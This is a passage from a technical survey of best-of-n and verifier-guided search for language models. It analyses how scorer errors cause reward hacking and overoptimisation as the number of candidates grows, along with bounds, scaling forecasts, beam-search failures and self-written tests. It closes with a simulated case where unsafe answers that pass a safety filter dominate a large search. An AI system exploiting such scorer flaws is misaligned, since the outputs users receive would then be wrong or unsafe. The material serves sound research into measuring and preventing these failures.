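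Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the ceiling using Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR. They compare a search with the best policy that raises the base model's probabilities by no more than a factor β on average. Once β exceeds 1/p, that ideal policy is always right. The shortfall of a search that returns the first passing answer is then

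(1 − p)(1 − p·J/s),

where s is the probability that a random sample passes. In the example with p = 0.05, this is 51%, which leaves the same 49% as before. Allowing a larger β makes no further difference.

When β is small, the ideal policy is only slightly better than the base model, so the shortfall from it is less informative about accuracy. Youden's index is also not enough to rank verifiers. A verifier with TPR 0.85 and no false passes has the same index as one with TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.05, but only the first has a ceiling of 100%.

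### The best right answer against the best wrong one

Best-of-n returns a right answer when the highest-scoring right answer outscores every wrong one. Yano and colleagues build their theory on this comparison. If each answer is right with probability p, a large batch of n contains about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones, and the top score in each group depends on the upper tail of that group's scores.

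If scores are normally distributed within each group, the highest of n draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) times the standard deviation. The difference between the groups' means matters most at small n, but as n grows, any difference in their standard deviations eventually outweighs it. This gives the four patterns described earlier, which Yano and colleagues call phases.

| Group with the higher mean | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy at first | Accuracy at large n |
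|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises | Tends to 100% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls | Recovers and tends to 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises | Falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls | Falls towards 0% |

In the third row, accuracy rises and then falls far below that of a random pick, because almost all of the highest scores belong to wrong answers. Under independent heavy-tailed errors, accuracy falls back only to that of a random pick.

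To estimate when the wrong answers catch up, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal. The mean gap then equals the spread gap times √(2 log n), which gives

n* = exp((mean gap)² / (2 · (spread gap)²)).

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a spread of 1. If wrong answers' scores have a spread of 1.5, n* is e², or about 7. If the spread is 1.25, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. A small error in the measured spreads can therefore change n* by a large factor.

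Yano and colleagues call n* a leading-order scale, not the exact peak. It was close to the peak in their simulations, but it isn't always. The table gives the exact accuracy for the two examples when 20% of answers are right.

| Budget n | Wrong-answer spread 1.5 (n* ≈ 7) | Wrong-answer spread 1.25 (n* ≈ 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 31% | 37% |
| 40 | 24% | 42% |
| 3,000 | 3% | 31% |

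In the first example, accuracy peaks at six candidates, close to n*. In the second, it peaks at about 40, and by n* the search has lost half of its gain in accuracy. The two maxima become equal only after the wrong answers have been catching up for some time, so accuracy can peak well before n*. The formula also ignores p, even though the larger group has more chances to produce a very high score.

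Yano and colleagues' measurements suggest that the third phase may be common. In 71% of the problem cases they examined, right answers had a higher mean score, while wrong answers had a wider spread of scores. Their summary figures for GSM8K answers by Llama-3-8B imply an n* of about 20 for the reward model RAMO and roughly 300 for a small Skywork reward model.

However, average accuracy over all problems rose between n = 32 and n = 8,192 for all four reward models in Yano and colleagues' full results table. With the small Skywork model, for example, it rose from 32.6% to 37.3%. On the problems where they report reward hacking, accuracy with the same model fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. These figures show how severe a decline can be, but they don't show how common such declines are, because the problems were chosen for their falling accuracy.

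This may be partly because the spread of scores is a poor guide to their upper tail. In the GSM8K data, the scores of wrong answers stretched further below their centre than above it for all six reward models. Very low scores increase the spread but are never selected in a best-of-n search. For some problems, the wrong answers may also need more than 8,192 candidates to catch up.

### How fast do errors disappear when right answers spread wider?

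When the scores of right answers have a wider spread than those of wrong answers, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of candidates, n, grows. It does so more slowly than with a perfect verifier, whose probability of failure falls exponentially with n. Let r be the spread of right answers' scores divided by that of wrong answers' scores. In Yano and colleagues' main formula, the probability of failure falls roughly as n^(−2(r−1)). A direct calculation gives n^(−(r²−1)), which falls faster.

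The direct calculation takes three steps:

- The best right answer lies about √(2 log n) right-answer spreads above the mean, which is r√(2 log n) wrong-answer spreads.
- A normal variable exceeds its mean by z spreads with a probability that shrinks like e^(−z²/2). For one wrong answer, this gives about n^(−r²).
- There are roughly n wrong answers, so the probability that any of them wins is about n · n^(−r²), or n^(−(r²−1)).

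Yano and colleagues derive this exponent themselves in an appendix and attribute the difference to error in their main text's extreme-value approximation. That approximation replaces the distribution of the best wrong score with a standard limiting form whose upper tail is exponential. It is accurate near a typical best wrong score, but a failure requires a wrong answer to score far above that level, where the normal tail falls much faster than an exponential one. In the exponent, r² equals 1 + 2(r − 1) + (r − 1)², and the approximation drops the (r − 1)² term.

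This hardly matters for r = 1.1, where the exponents are 0.20 and 0.21, but for r = 2 they are 2 and 3. We can test which exponent is better by exact integration, using equal means, r = 2, and batches with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Right and wrong answers in the batch | Probability that a wrong answer wins |
|---|---|
| 50 of each | 0.87% |
| 500 of each | 0.0032% |
| 5,000 of each | 0.0000063% |

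Each row has ten times as many answers as the one above, so an exponent of 2 would divide failures by 100 and an exponent of 3 by 1,000. The actual factors are about 270 and 510, which correspond to exponents of 2.4 and 2.7. The exponent is approaching 3 slowly because the full formula also contains logarithmic factors. Neither 2 nor 3 therefore gives a precise forecast for a search of practical size.

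### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Stroebl and colleagues class it as an "oracle" verifier, one without false passes. The ceiling on the search's success rate is therefore 100% for any problem where the base model sometimes writes a proof the checker accepts. If one attempt in 1,000 produces such a proof, the search needs 1,000 attempts on average. Rejecting some valid proofs only makes the search longer.

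This guarantee holds unless the checker has bugs or the proof adds extra assumptions, but it covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. In the proof language Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 10 equals 0. Someone might try to ask whether subtracting 10 from some number other than 10 can give 0. In ordinary arithmetic the answer is no, but Lean would accept a proof that 3 works.

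If a person writes the formal statement once and gets it wrong, every candidate shares the mistake, and no amount of search can correct it. If the base model writes a new formal statement with each proof, the search can favour mistaken statements because they are easier to prove. Suppose 10% of attempts misstate the problem, and half of those produce a valid proof, while only 1% of the faithful attempts do. About 85% of the accepted proofs would then prove the wrong statement, even though the checker made no errors.

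## How can the scorer's error enter a scaling prediction?

The gain from a larger search depends on how often a batch of candidates contains a good one and how often the scorer then picks it. The best-known scaling laws for repeated sampling cover only the first factor. Researchers have added the scorer's error in several ways, which need different inputs and can lead to very different recommendations for the same search.

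### Predictions that assume perfect selection

If the base model answers a problem correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of n candidates is correct, called pass@n, is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The probability of failure therefore falls exponentially with n on a single problem, but much more slowly when averaged over many problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that pass@n often rises almost linearly with the logarithm of n. They modelled it with an exponentiated power law, pass@n ≈ exp(−a·n^(−b)), where a and b are fitted constants. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks, an open model solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

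Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the power law to the way success rates vary between problems. If the density of the per-attempt success rate p across problems behaves like c·p^(b−1) near zero, the average probability of failure after n attempts shrinks like c·Γ(b)·n^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. With the density 1/(2√p), for example, b is 1/2 and the average success rate is one third. About 9% of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts and 0.9% after 10,000. If every problem had a success rate of one third, 100 attempts would solve practically all of them.

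Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem in 27% of attempts, averaged over 128 problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

These curves show what search achieves with a perfect selector. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite counts a task as solved if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's own tests, but a developer with a new bug has no such tests. In Iyengar's MATH data, pass@n for the same Llama model reaches 98%, while a majority vote over its answers stays near 43%.

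### Adding the chance that selection succeeds

The correction counts the right candidates in the batch. Let A(k, n) be the probability that the scorer picks a right answer when k of the n candidates are right. Yano and colleagues write the probability that best-of-n returns a right answer as

S(n) = Σ (n choose k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k) · A(k, n), summed over k from 0 to n.

With a perfect scorer, A is 1 whenever k is at least 1, so the sum equals pass@n. With a random pick, A is k/n, so the sum equals p for every n.

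Suppose p is 0.2 and n is 3. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones.

| Right answers in the batch | Probability | Scorer picks a right one | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 63% | 24.3% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 89% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% |

The search returns a right answer 34% of the time, while pass@3 is 49%. When n is large, a batch usually contains close to np right answers, so S(n) is close to the probability of selecting a right answer from such a batch. Yano and colleagues prove this when A changes slowly near k = np.

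Leaving A out of a scaling prediction can cause large errors. Iyengar fitted a power law to pass@n and used it to forecast success with real verifiers, but the forecasts were off by 6 to 24 percentage points.

The sum is exact for a given problem, but it requires A, or an equivalent for quality that isn't simply right or wrong. There are four main ways to supply it.

| Approach | What it needs | What it gives | Main weakness |
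|---|---|---|---|
| Curve in the square root of KL | True quality at a range of budgets | Quality at larger budgets, including a peak | No theory yet predicts the term that causes the decline |
| Mean squared error | The scorer's average squared error and a coverage coefficient | A limit on the loss at each budget | It covers the worst case, so it can be far too pessimistic |
| Amount of preference data | The number of comparisons used to train the scorer | How the best achievable gain grows with data | Its theory contains no decline |
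| Error tail or calibration curve | Labelled candidates, or an assumed error distribution | Quality up to the size of the pool, or the limit at large n | Errors too rare to appear in the pool |

### Fitting a curve in the square root of KL

Gao and colleagues fitted the curve R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The curve has a linear and a quadratic term, and the normal model from earlier accounts for the linear one. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality among ordinary candidates. If quality and error are independent and normal, the shrinkage factor is ρ², and the standard deviation of the scores is 1/ρ times that of quality. The winner's expected quality is therefore ρ·m(n) standard deviations above average, where m(n) is the expected highest of n standard normal draws.

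The ratio of m(n) to d barely changes over practical budgets, rising from 1.30 at n = 10 to 1.34 at n = 10,000, and it approaches √2 very slowly. The gain is therefore almost linear in d, with slope α ≈ 1.3ρ. The slope is about 0.9 for a correlation of 0.7 and about 1.3 for a perfect scorer. Under this model, a developer could estimate α from a modest sample of labelled candidates without running a large search.

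In the same model β is zero. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, but they don't derive the form of the quadratic term. We can work out what that term would imply for the calibration curve Q(u), the average quality at score quantile u. For the winner of best-of-n, log(1 − u) averages −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which at large n is −log n minus a constant. The quadratic term −βd² is also −β·log n plus a constant at large n, so a component β·log(1 − u) in Q would produce it, up to a constant. With β = 0.2, this component lowers quality by 0.46 standard deviations each time the score becomes ten times rarer.

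Such a component has no lower limit as u approaches 1. If true quality is bounded, the formula must eventually fail, though perhaps only at budgets nobody will run. For instance, independent heavy-tailed errors return quality to the base model's average and no lower, while the fitted curve keeps falling.

β is also hard to estimate from small searches. Compare α = 1, β = 0.20 with α = 0.92, β = 0.15. The two curves meet at n = 32, and at smaller budgets they never differ by more than about 0.03 standard deviations. The first peaks at about 1,400 candidates and the second at about 34,000. An experiment with 32 candidates per prompt would need very precise quality measurements to tell them apart.

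The formula would be much more useful if we could predict β from an ordinary test of the scorer. Gao and colleagues looked for a way to do this by comparing reward models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. They suspected that models with the same validation loss, a measure of how well they predict held-out comparisons, would be equally robust to search. Gold scores at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. But scores at a single n can't separate α from β, so they don't show that validation loss predicts where quality peaks.

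### A bound from the mean squared error

Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with a better policy, where a policy is a probability distribution over outputs. Their *coverage coefficient* C is the ratio of an output's probability under the better policy to its probability under the base model, averaged over the better policy's outputs. If the better policy returns a random output from the base model's best 10%, it is 10 times as likely as the base model to produce each of those outputs, so C is 10.

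The other input is ε, the root mean squared scorer error over the base model's outputs. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the average quality of best-of-n falls short of the better policy's by at most a constant times

C·log(1/ε)/n + ε·√n.

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as the better policy's. The second term grows because a larger search finds rarer errors. The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times C·log(1/ε). With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and the unknown constants set to 1, the two terms have the following values.

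| Budget n | Too few candidates | Scorer error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is smallest at about 440 candidates. In general, the best n grows like (C·log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the bound at that n grows like (C·ε²·log(1/ε))^(1/3). The unknown constants matter in practice. If the first term's constant were ten times larger relative to the second's, the best n would be nearly five times as large.

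The √n comes from the most harmful way to arrange errors of a given average size. Suppose the scorer is right about almost every output but overrates one in n by ε√n. The squared error is nε² on 1/n of the outputs, so the mean squared error is ε². A batch of n contains at least one overrated output about 63% of the time, and the search returns it if the error raises its score above those of the good candidates. With ε = 0.01 and n = 440, the scorer overrates one output in 440 by 0.21.

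Huang and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors. For any ε up to 1/4 and any n above some constant, there is a problem with small C on which best-of-n loses at least about ε√n. For every n, there is a problem on which it loses at least about ε^(2/3). Therefore, no choice of n can guarantee that the loss shrinks faster than ε^(2/3) as the scorer improves. Their own selection method, InferenceTimePessimism, is guaranteed to lose at most an amount proportional to ε.

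The theorem allows a different problem for each n. So it shows that the guarantee can't be improved using only C and ε, but not that any one scorer's quality falls along a √n curve. A rising upper bound on the loss also doesn't imply that the loss itself rises. For example, more search is never harmful when the error is independent and normal with ε = 0.01, even though the most harmful arrangement of errors has the same ε.

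The recommended budget also depends heavily on the coverage assumption. Huang and colleagues prove a stronger result for cases where the *largest* ratio between the two policies' probabilities is bounded, not just the average. The first term then becomes exp(−n/C∞), where C∞ is the largest ratio. For the policy that returns a random output from the best 10%, C∞ is also 10. With constants again set to 1, the best budget drops from 440 to about 50, and the bound drops from 0.31 to 0.08. The largest and average ratios differ greatly when the better policy relies partly on outputs that the base model almost never produces.

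Mean squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, although that scale doesn't affect which candidate best-of-n selects. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative. The bound explains why average accuracy can't guarantee safety at large n, but it is much less useful for choosing between 100 and 1,000 candidates with a particular reward model.

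### How much does more preference data help?

A developer may not know the scorer's error but usually knows how many comparisons the scorer was trained on. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use that number, M, and the KL budget, K, to derive a limit on the gain.

In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction q of all responses relevant. The base model knows nothing about quality, so its average gain is zero. For any method of using the comparisons, they prove that

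gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2qM))).

The data limit comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2qM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other responses, so their expected quality is average. At best, the search finds the highest-quality response among those 2qM, and the expected maximum of 2qM normal variables grows like the square root of log(2qM).

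Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is nearly attainable by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which uses all M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The search then picks the best relevant response. This achieves the same growth, with √M in place of M inside the logarithm. Since log √M is half of log M, the upper and lower limits eventually differ by a factor of √2. The result also holds for noisy comparisons, although the noise changes the constant in the lower limit.

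The smaller of K and log(qM) limits the gain, so adding only search, which raises K, or only data, which raises M, stops helping once that term is the larger one. Since K is roughly log n − 1 for best-of-n, the largest useful n can grow at most in proportion to M.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched over up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of candidates. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks for four choices of f. The table gives the share of variance (R²) that each fit explained for best-of-n.

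| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The noise changed about a third of the labels. With exact labels, √(log M) also fitted best for the two larger proxies, with R² of 0.989 and 0.972, and it did better than log M in paired tests. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M did not differ significantly.

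The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it provides little evidence for √(log M) over log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M. When the two curves are matched at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even after another 10,000-fold increase in data, they would still be fairly close, with a total rise 2.5 times the measured one under log M and 2.1 times under √(log M). Under both, each additional unit of gain requires many times the data already collected.

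The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The gains may therefore come partly from seeing more kinds of prompt, and the same number of comparisons spread over more prompts might give a different curve. An earlier result from Gao and colleagues supports the idea that new information is what matters. Training for four passes over the same comparisons didn't improve gold scores compared with one pass, while one pass over four times as much data improved them substantially.

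The theory cannot explain overoptimisation. In the proof, the proxy's score is the expected quality of a response given all the comparisons. With a score this well calibrated, the expected true quality of any selection equals its expected score. A larger KL budget can raise both or leave them unchanged but can't lower either, so the predicted curve rises and then plateaus. Aouad and colleagues warn that exceeding the recommended KL budget risks overoptimisation, but in their model the extra search would only be wasted. Real reward models can be badly calibrated. Because the experiment recorded only the highest gold score for each proxy, its fits don't describe the decline after the peak or the budget at which it begins.

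### Using the error's tail or the calibration curve

With enough labelled candidates, we can estimate the expected quality of best-of-n directly from the pool, for any n up to the pool's size, without a theory of the scorer's error.

Going beyond the pool requires an assumption about the tail of the error. The tail regimes from earlier give the limit at infinite n, and Gui and colleagues also calculate how fast quality approaches it. If the errors are independent of quality and follow a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the advantage over a random pick is roughly

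(ν + 1)·Γ(1 + 1/ν)·Var(quality)/s(n),

where s(n) is the error that one candidate in n exceeds. Suppose half the candidates are good, ν is 3 and the scale is 1. The formula predicts an advantage of about 20 percentage points at n = 100, where the exact figure is about 16. At n = 10,000 both are about 4 points, so the approximation is already good at budgets that people might use.

The corresponding formula for normal errors is much less accurate. When answers are either right or wrong and the error has standard deviation σ, the probability of returning a wrong answer shrinks roughly like exp(−√(2·log n)/σ). With σ = 1, this gives 2.4% at n = 1,000 and 1.4% at n = 10,000, but the true figures were 14% and 7% in the earlier example where 20% of candidates were good. The formula describes only the leading behaviour at enormous values of n. If the error distribution and the share of good candidates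 are both known, calculating the winner's quality directly is better.

If the scorer's errors have exactly exponential tails, quality approaches its plateau at a geometric rate. Once the number of candidates, n, is large enough that the winning score almost always lies in the exponential part of the tail, adding more candidates improves quality by practically nothing.

### How far can one extrapolate?

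A small pool can miss errors that ruin a larger search, as in the earlier example of a defect in the top 0.1% of scores. Gui and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such errors can matter. Suppose two scorers have the same calibration curve except in the top fraction δ of scores. The expected qualities of their best-of-n winners then differ by at most

(range of quality) · (1 − (1 − δ)^n).

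The second factor is the probability that at least one of n candidates falls in the top fraction δ. For a defect in the top 0.01% of scores, this probability has the following values.

| Budget n | Largest possible change, as a share of the quality range |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

A test with 100 candidates would almost certainly miss this defect, which could remove most of the benefit of a search over 10,000.

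Averaging over more prompts makes the estimate at n = 256 more precise, but it doesn't show how quality varies among the top-ranked candidates. With 256 candidates for each of 500 prompts, about 13 of the 128,000 candidates are in the top 0.01% for their prompts. Their ranks don't identify them, because the best of 256 is ranked first whether it belongs to the top 1% or the top 0.01%.

The rare heavy-tailed errors described earlier are one such defect. If they replace a fraction η of a scorer's normal errors, the scorer still picks the same winner from a batch of n as it would without them, with probability at least (1 − η)^n. Halving η therefore doubles the range of budgets over which the quality curves with and without these errors look alike, but it doesn't change the quality that either curve approaches as n grows.

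Gui and colleagues advise against ever extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool. They suggest identifying the tail regime by plotting, on a logarithmic scale, how often wrong answers exceed each score. This plot can rule out some scorers, but like the curve, it can't show what happens beyond the sample, since it ends at the highest sampled score.

Extrapolation can still work, as it did when Gao and colleagues predicted results for 60,000 candidates from measurements up to 1,000. Their scorers evidently had no hidden defect in that range large enough to make the prediction wrong. Other scorers might have one, so a forecast beyond the measured range needs support from outside the data, such as a proof that a verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

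### Averages hide different peaks

A formula can fit the average over prompts well without describing any single prompt. The curve in the square root of KL is an extreme case, because averaging several such curves gives a curve of exactly the same form.

Suppose α is 1 for every prompt, and β is 0.3 for half of the prompts and 0.15 for the other half. The average curve has α = 1 and β = 0.225.

| Prompts | β | Peak budget | Gain at the peak | Gain at n = 380 |
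|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.3 | 43 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Second half | 0.15 | 180,000 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| All prompts | 0.225 | 380 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The best single budget is 380, about nine times too large for one group and far too small for the other. Choosing the right budget for each group would raise the average gain only from 1.11 to 1.25, because these curves are flat near their peaks. The loss from using a single budget can be much larger when quality drops sharply after the peak, as in the earlier example where average accuracy peaked twice.

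Averaging the scorer's error rates across problems can also distort a forecast, because verifiers' error rates often differ between easy and hard problems. Iyengar measured a 4.8-point gain from nine judge calls on GPQA. A forecast that used the judges' average error rates predicted 10.0 points, while one that kept each problem's own candidates and judge verdicts together predicted 4.6. On software repair, estimating a language-model verifier's error rates separately for each issue roughly halved the forecast error, from 5.35 to 2.74 points.

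Pooling scores across problems can also make a scorer look better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that a correct patch outscored an incorrect one 79% of the time when the two could come from any issues, but 75% when both came from the same issue. The pooled figure was higher partly because the scorer gave higher scores to patches for easy issues, which doesn't help best-of-n choose among patches for one issue.

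### Forecasts checked against held-out samples

Iyengar ran the most direct comparison of a forecast that models the verifier with one that only fits a curve. The first, called SPLIT, uses a small labelled sample to estimate how difficulty varies between problems and how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, then calculates success at larger budgets. The second fits a power law to the success rates in the same sample. The table gives the average forecast error in percentage points.

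| Task and selection method | Largest budget | SPLIT | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, original tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Software repair, pass threshold on a model's score | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Software repair, highest score wins | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics and programming, pass@n | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

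SPLIT's advantage over a power law is largest when false passes limit success, because a power law fitted to the early rise keeps predicting growth after the real curve has levelled off. With real test suites, the advantage is statistically significant but only about half a percentage point. For pass@n, which involves no selection, the power law is slightly better.

SPLIT also did worse when the search returned the highest-scoring patch, the case closest to ordinary best-of-n. Its forecasts for this case depended strongly on the upper tail of the score distribution. An early version took the tail from the data and overpredicted success by 5 points. Replacing that tail with a normal one made the forecast 7 points too low. The budgets were no more than 16, so uncertainty about the tail can make a forecast inaccurate long before n reaches the thousands.

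The small sample must also resemble the system in use. Iyengar treated 175 software-repair systems as repeated attempts at the same issues and forecast how many issues at least one of them would solve. When a small sample consisted of the oldest systems, every forecasting method gave estimates that were far too low, because the later systems were much stronger.

Choosing between options requires less accurate predictions than forecasting success does. Iyengar used SPLIT to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute among base models, candidates and verifier calls. On MATH with a simulated verifier, SPLIT's largest forecast error across the options averaged 11.1 percentage points, but the option it chose averaged only 0.54 points below the best one in hindsight. Most of the error affected all the options alike, so it barely changed their ranking.

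## What changes when the search is more than picking the best of n samples?

The formulas for best-of-n assume that the base model writes each candidate independently and that scores affect only the final choice. Many searches don't work this way. A verifier may discard a solution before the base model finishes writing it. In an evolutionary search, the base model revises the candidates that scored well, so the scores influence what it writes next. Other systems combine several scorers, or use one model to write both the candidates and their tests.

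When a search prunes or revises candidates, a single calibration curve Q(u) no longer determines the result, because the curve describes the outputs of a fixed base model and the search changes the distribution that candidates come from.

### Pruning partial solutions

Step-level beam search builds several solutions in parallel, one step at a time. For example, the base model might write 32 possible first steps, and the search keeps the four that a verifier scores highest. The model then writes eight possible next steps for each, and the search keeps the four highest-scoring of the resulting 32 partial solutions. This repeats until the four solutions are complete.

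Pruning saves compute when the verifier correctly identifies bad starts, but solutions that continue from the same start can all fail together. In an invented example, the base model writes a workable first step half the time. It reaches the right answer 40% of the time from a workable step and never from a bad one. A verifier picks a workable first step 90% of the time, and all n solutions continue from whichever step it picks. The table gives the probability that at least one of the n solutions is right.

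| Complete solutions n | Independent samples | All from one selected first step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 36% |
| 4 | 59% | 78% |
| 8 | 83% | 88% |
| 16 | 97% | 90% |
| 32 | more than 99% | 90% |

Pruning partial solutions helps when n is small. At larger n, independent sampling does better, because under pruning a scorer's mistake about the first step ruins every remaining solution.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found this kind of reversal in real models. It compared beam search with repeated sampling at equal numbers of complete solutions, from 1 to 32, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B fine-tuned on GSM8K or MATH. The verifiers were either outcome value models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, or process reward models, which judge whether the steps so far are correct.

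On GSM8K, beam search guided by a process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points with one solution. It was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook beam search guided by an outcome value model at only four solutions. The table gives beam search's lead over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points.

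| MATH problems | Outcome value model, n = 1 | Outcome value model, n = 32 | Process reward model, n = 1 | Process reward model, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search had an advantage in this comparison. It generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept, so it used several times as much compute for the same number of complete solutions.

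To find the cause, Yu and colleagues had the base model complete each partial solution several times, and counted the partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by an outcome value model, depending on the model and dataset, the base model had written valid partial solutions at some step but the value model had kept none of them. These failures were most common at steps where few candidates were valid.

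When the search kept eight candidates at each step, choosing them from a larger pool did not raise the share of problems solved and sometimes lowered it. This is the study's closest result to overoptimisation, because a larger pool contains more bad steps that the verifier overrates, and these can take some of the eight places.

The reversal is a weaker finding than it may appear. Beam search kept improving as the number of complete solutions grew, but more slowly than repeated sampling. Yu and colleagues also measured pass@n, not the accuracy of a final choice. Someone who needs a single answer still has to choose among the 32 independent solutions, and the scorer can make mistakes there too. Repeated sampling is therefore most attractive when there is a reliable final check, such as a proof checker.

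### When the same model writes the code and the tests

A model can write its own tests for a programming task, and the search can return the candidate that passes the most. This works well if the tests catch the programs' mistakes. But if the model has misunderstood the task, it may write wrong programs along with tests that accept them.

More tests can't fix an error that all of them share. Suppose each test independently catches a typical wrong program 60% of the time. Five tests then let through 1% of wrong programs, and 30 let through almost none. Now suppose that 10% of wrong programs rest on a misunderstanding that none of the model's tests would expose. Five tests then let through 10.9% of wrong programs and 30 let through 10.0%, so adding tests barely lowers the false-pass ceiling.

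In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such misunderstandings on purpose by adding a false statement to programming tasks, for example that an input list is always sorted. They did not change the task itself or the hidden tests that defined correctness. Five models each wrote 64 programs per task for one or more of three benchmarks. A verifier given the same false statement wrote the tests used for selection.

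The false statement lowered the share of tasks with a correct final program in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.4 percentage points on average. About half of this loss came from selection failures, where the search returned a wrong program even though at least one of the 64 was correct. The share of tasks with such failures rose by 4.3 points. The rest came from tasks where none of the 64 programs was correct any more. Selection failures rose in all 11 combinations, but the increase was statistically significant in only four.

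The false statement changed the tests as expected. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote tests for HumanEval+, 41% of the lists in them were unsorted under the original prompt, 22% with the false statement, and 42% with a true but irrelevant statement. In another comparison, He and colleagues kept one set of programs fixed and removed the false statement only from the prompt for writing tests. Selection failures fell by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on which model wrote the tests, which is good evidence that the tests contributed to the failures.

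Writing more tests made little difference to the rate of selection failures. The table shows the change, in percentage points, when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 30 tests instead of five.

| Prompt | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| False statement added | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| Irrelevant statement added | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Original | −0.5 | −0.2 |

He and colleagues attribute the small benefit to a blind spot that the additional tests share. This is plausible, but extra tests helped just as little with the original prompt, so the false statement that lists would be sorted can't be the whole reason. The blind spot was also only partial, because about a third of the 7-billion-parameter model's test lists for HumanEval+ were unsorted even with that statement in the prompt. The model may also repeat other mistakes, such as expecting the wrong output for a test.

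The experiment shows what happens when a prompt contains a false statement, but it doesn't measure how often real prompts contain one. The models tested are also old by late 2026, and a newer model might detect that the statement conflicts with the rest of the task.

### Ranking what a safety filter accepts

Some systems use one scorer to reject unsafe answers and another to rank those that remain. Ranking is then ordinary best-of-n over the accepted answers. An unsafe answer that passes the filter is harmless if it ranks low, but if the ranking scorer overrates such answers, they can become the usual output of a large search even when few pass the filter.

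*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated search that filters candidates for safety, then ranks those that pass. The filter accepts 40% of candidates, and one in 40 of those accepted is unsafe. Safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The ranking errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. Although the filter's accuracy stays the same, the search returns an unsafe answer about 2% of the time with one candidate and more than 99.9% of the time with 8,192.

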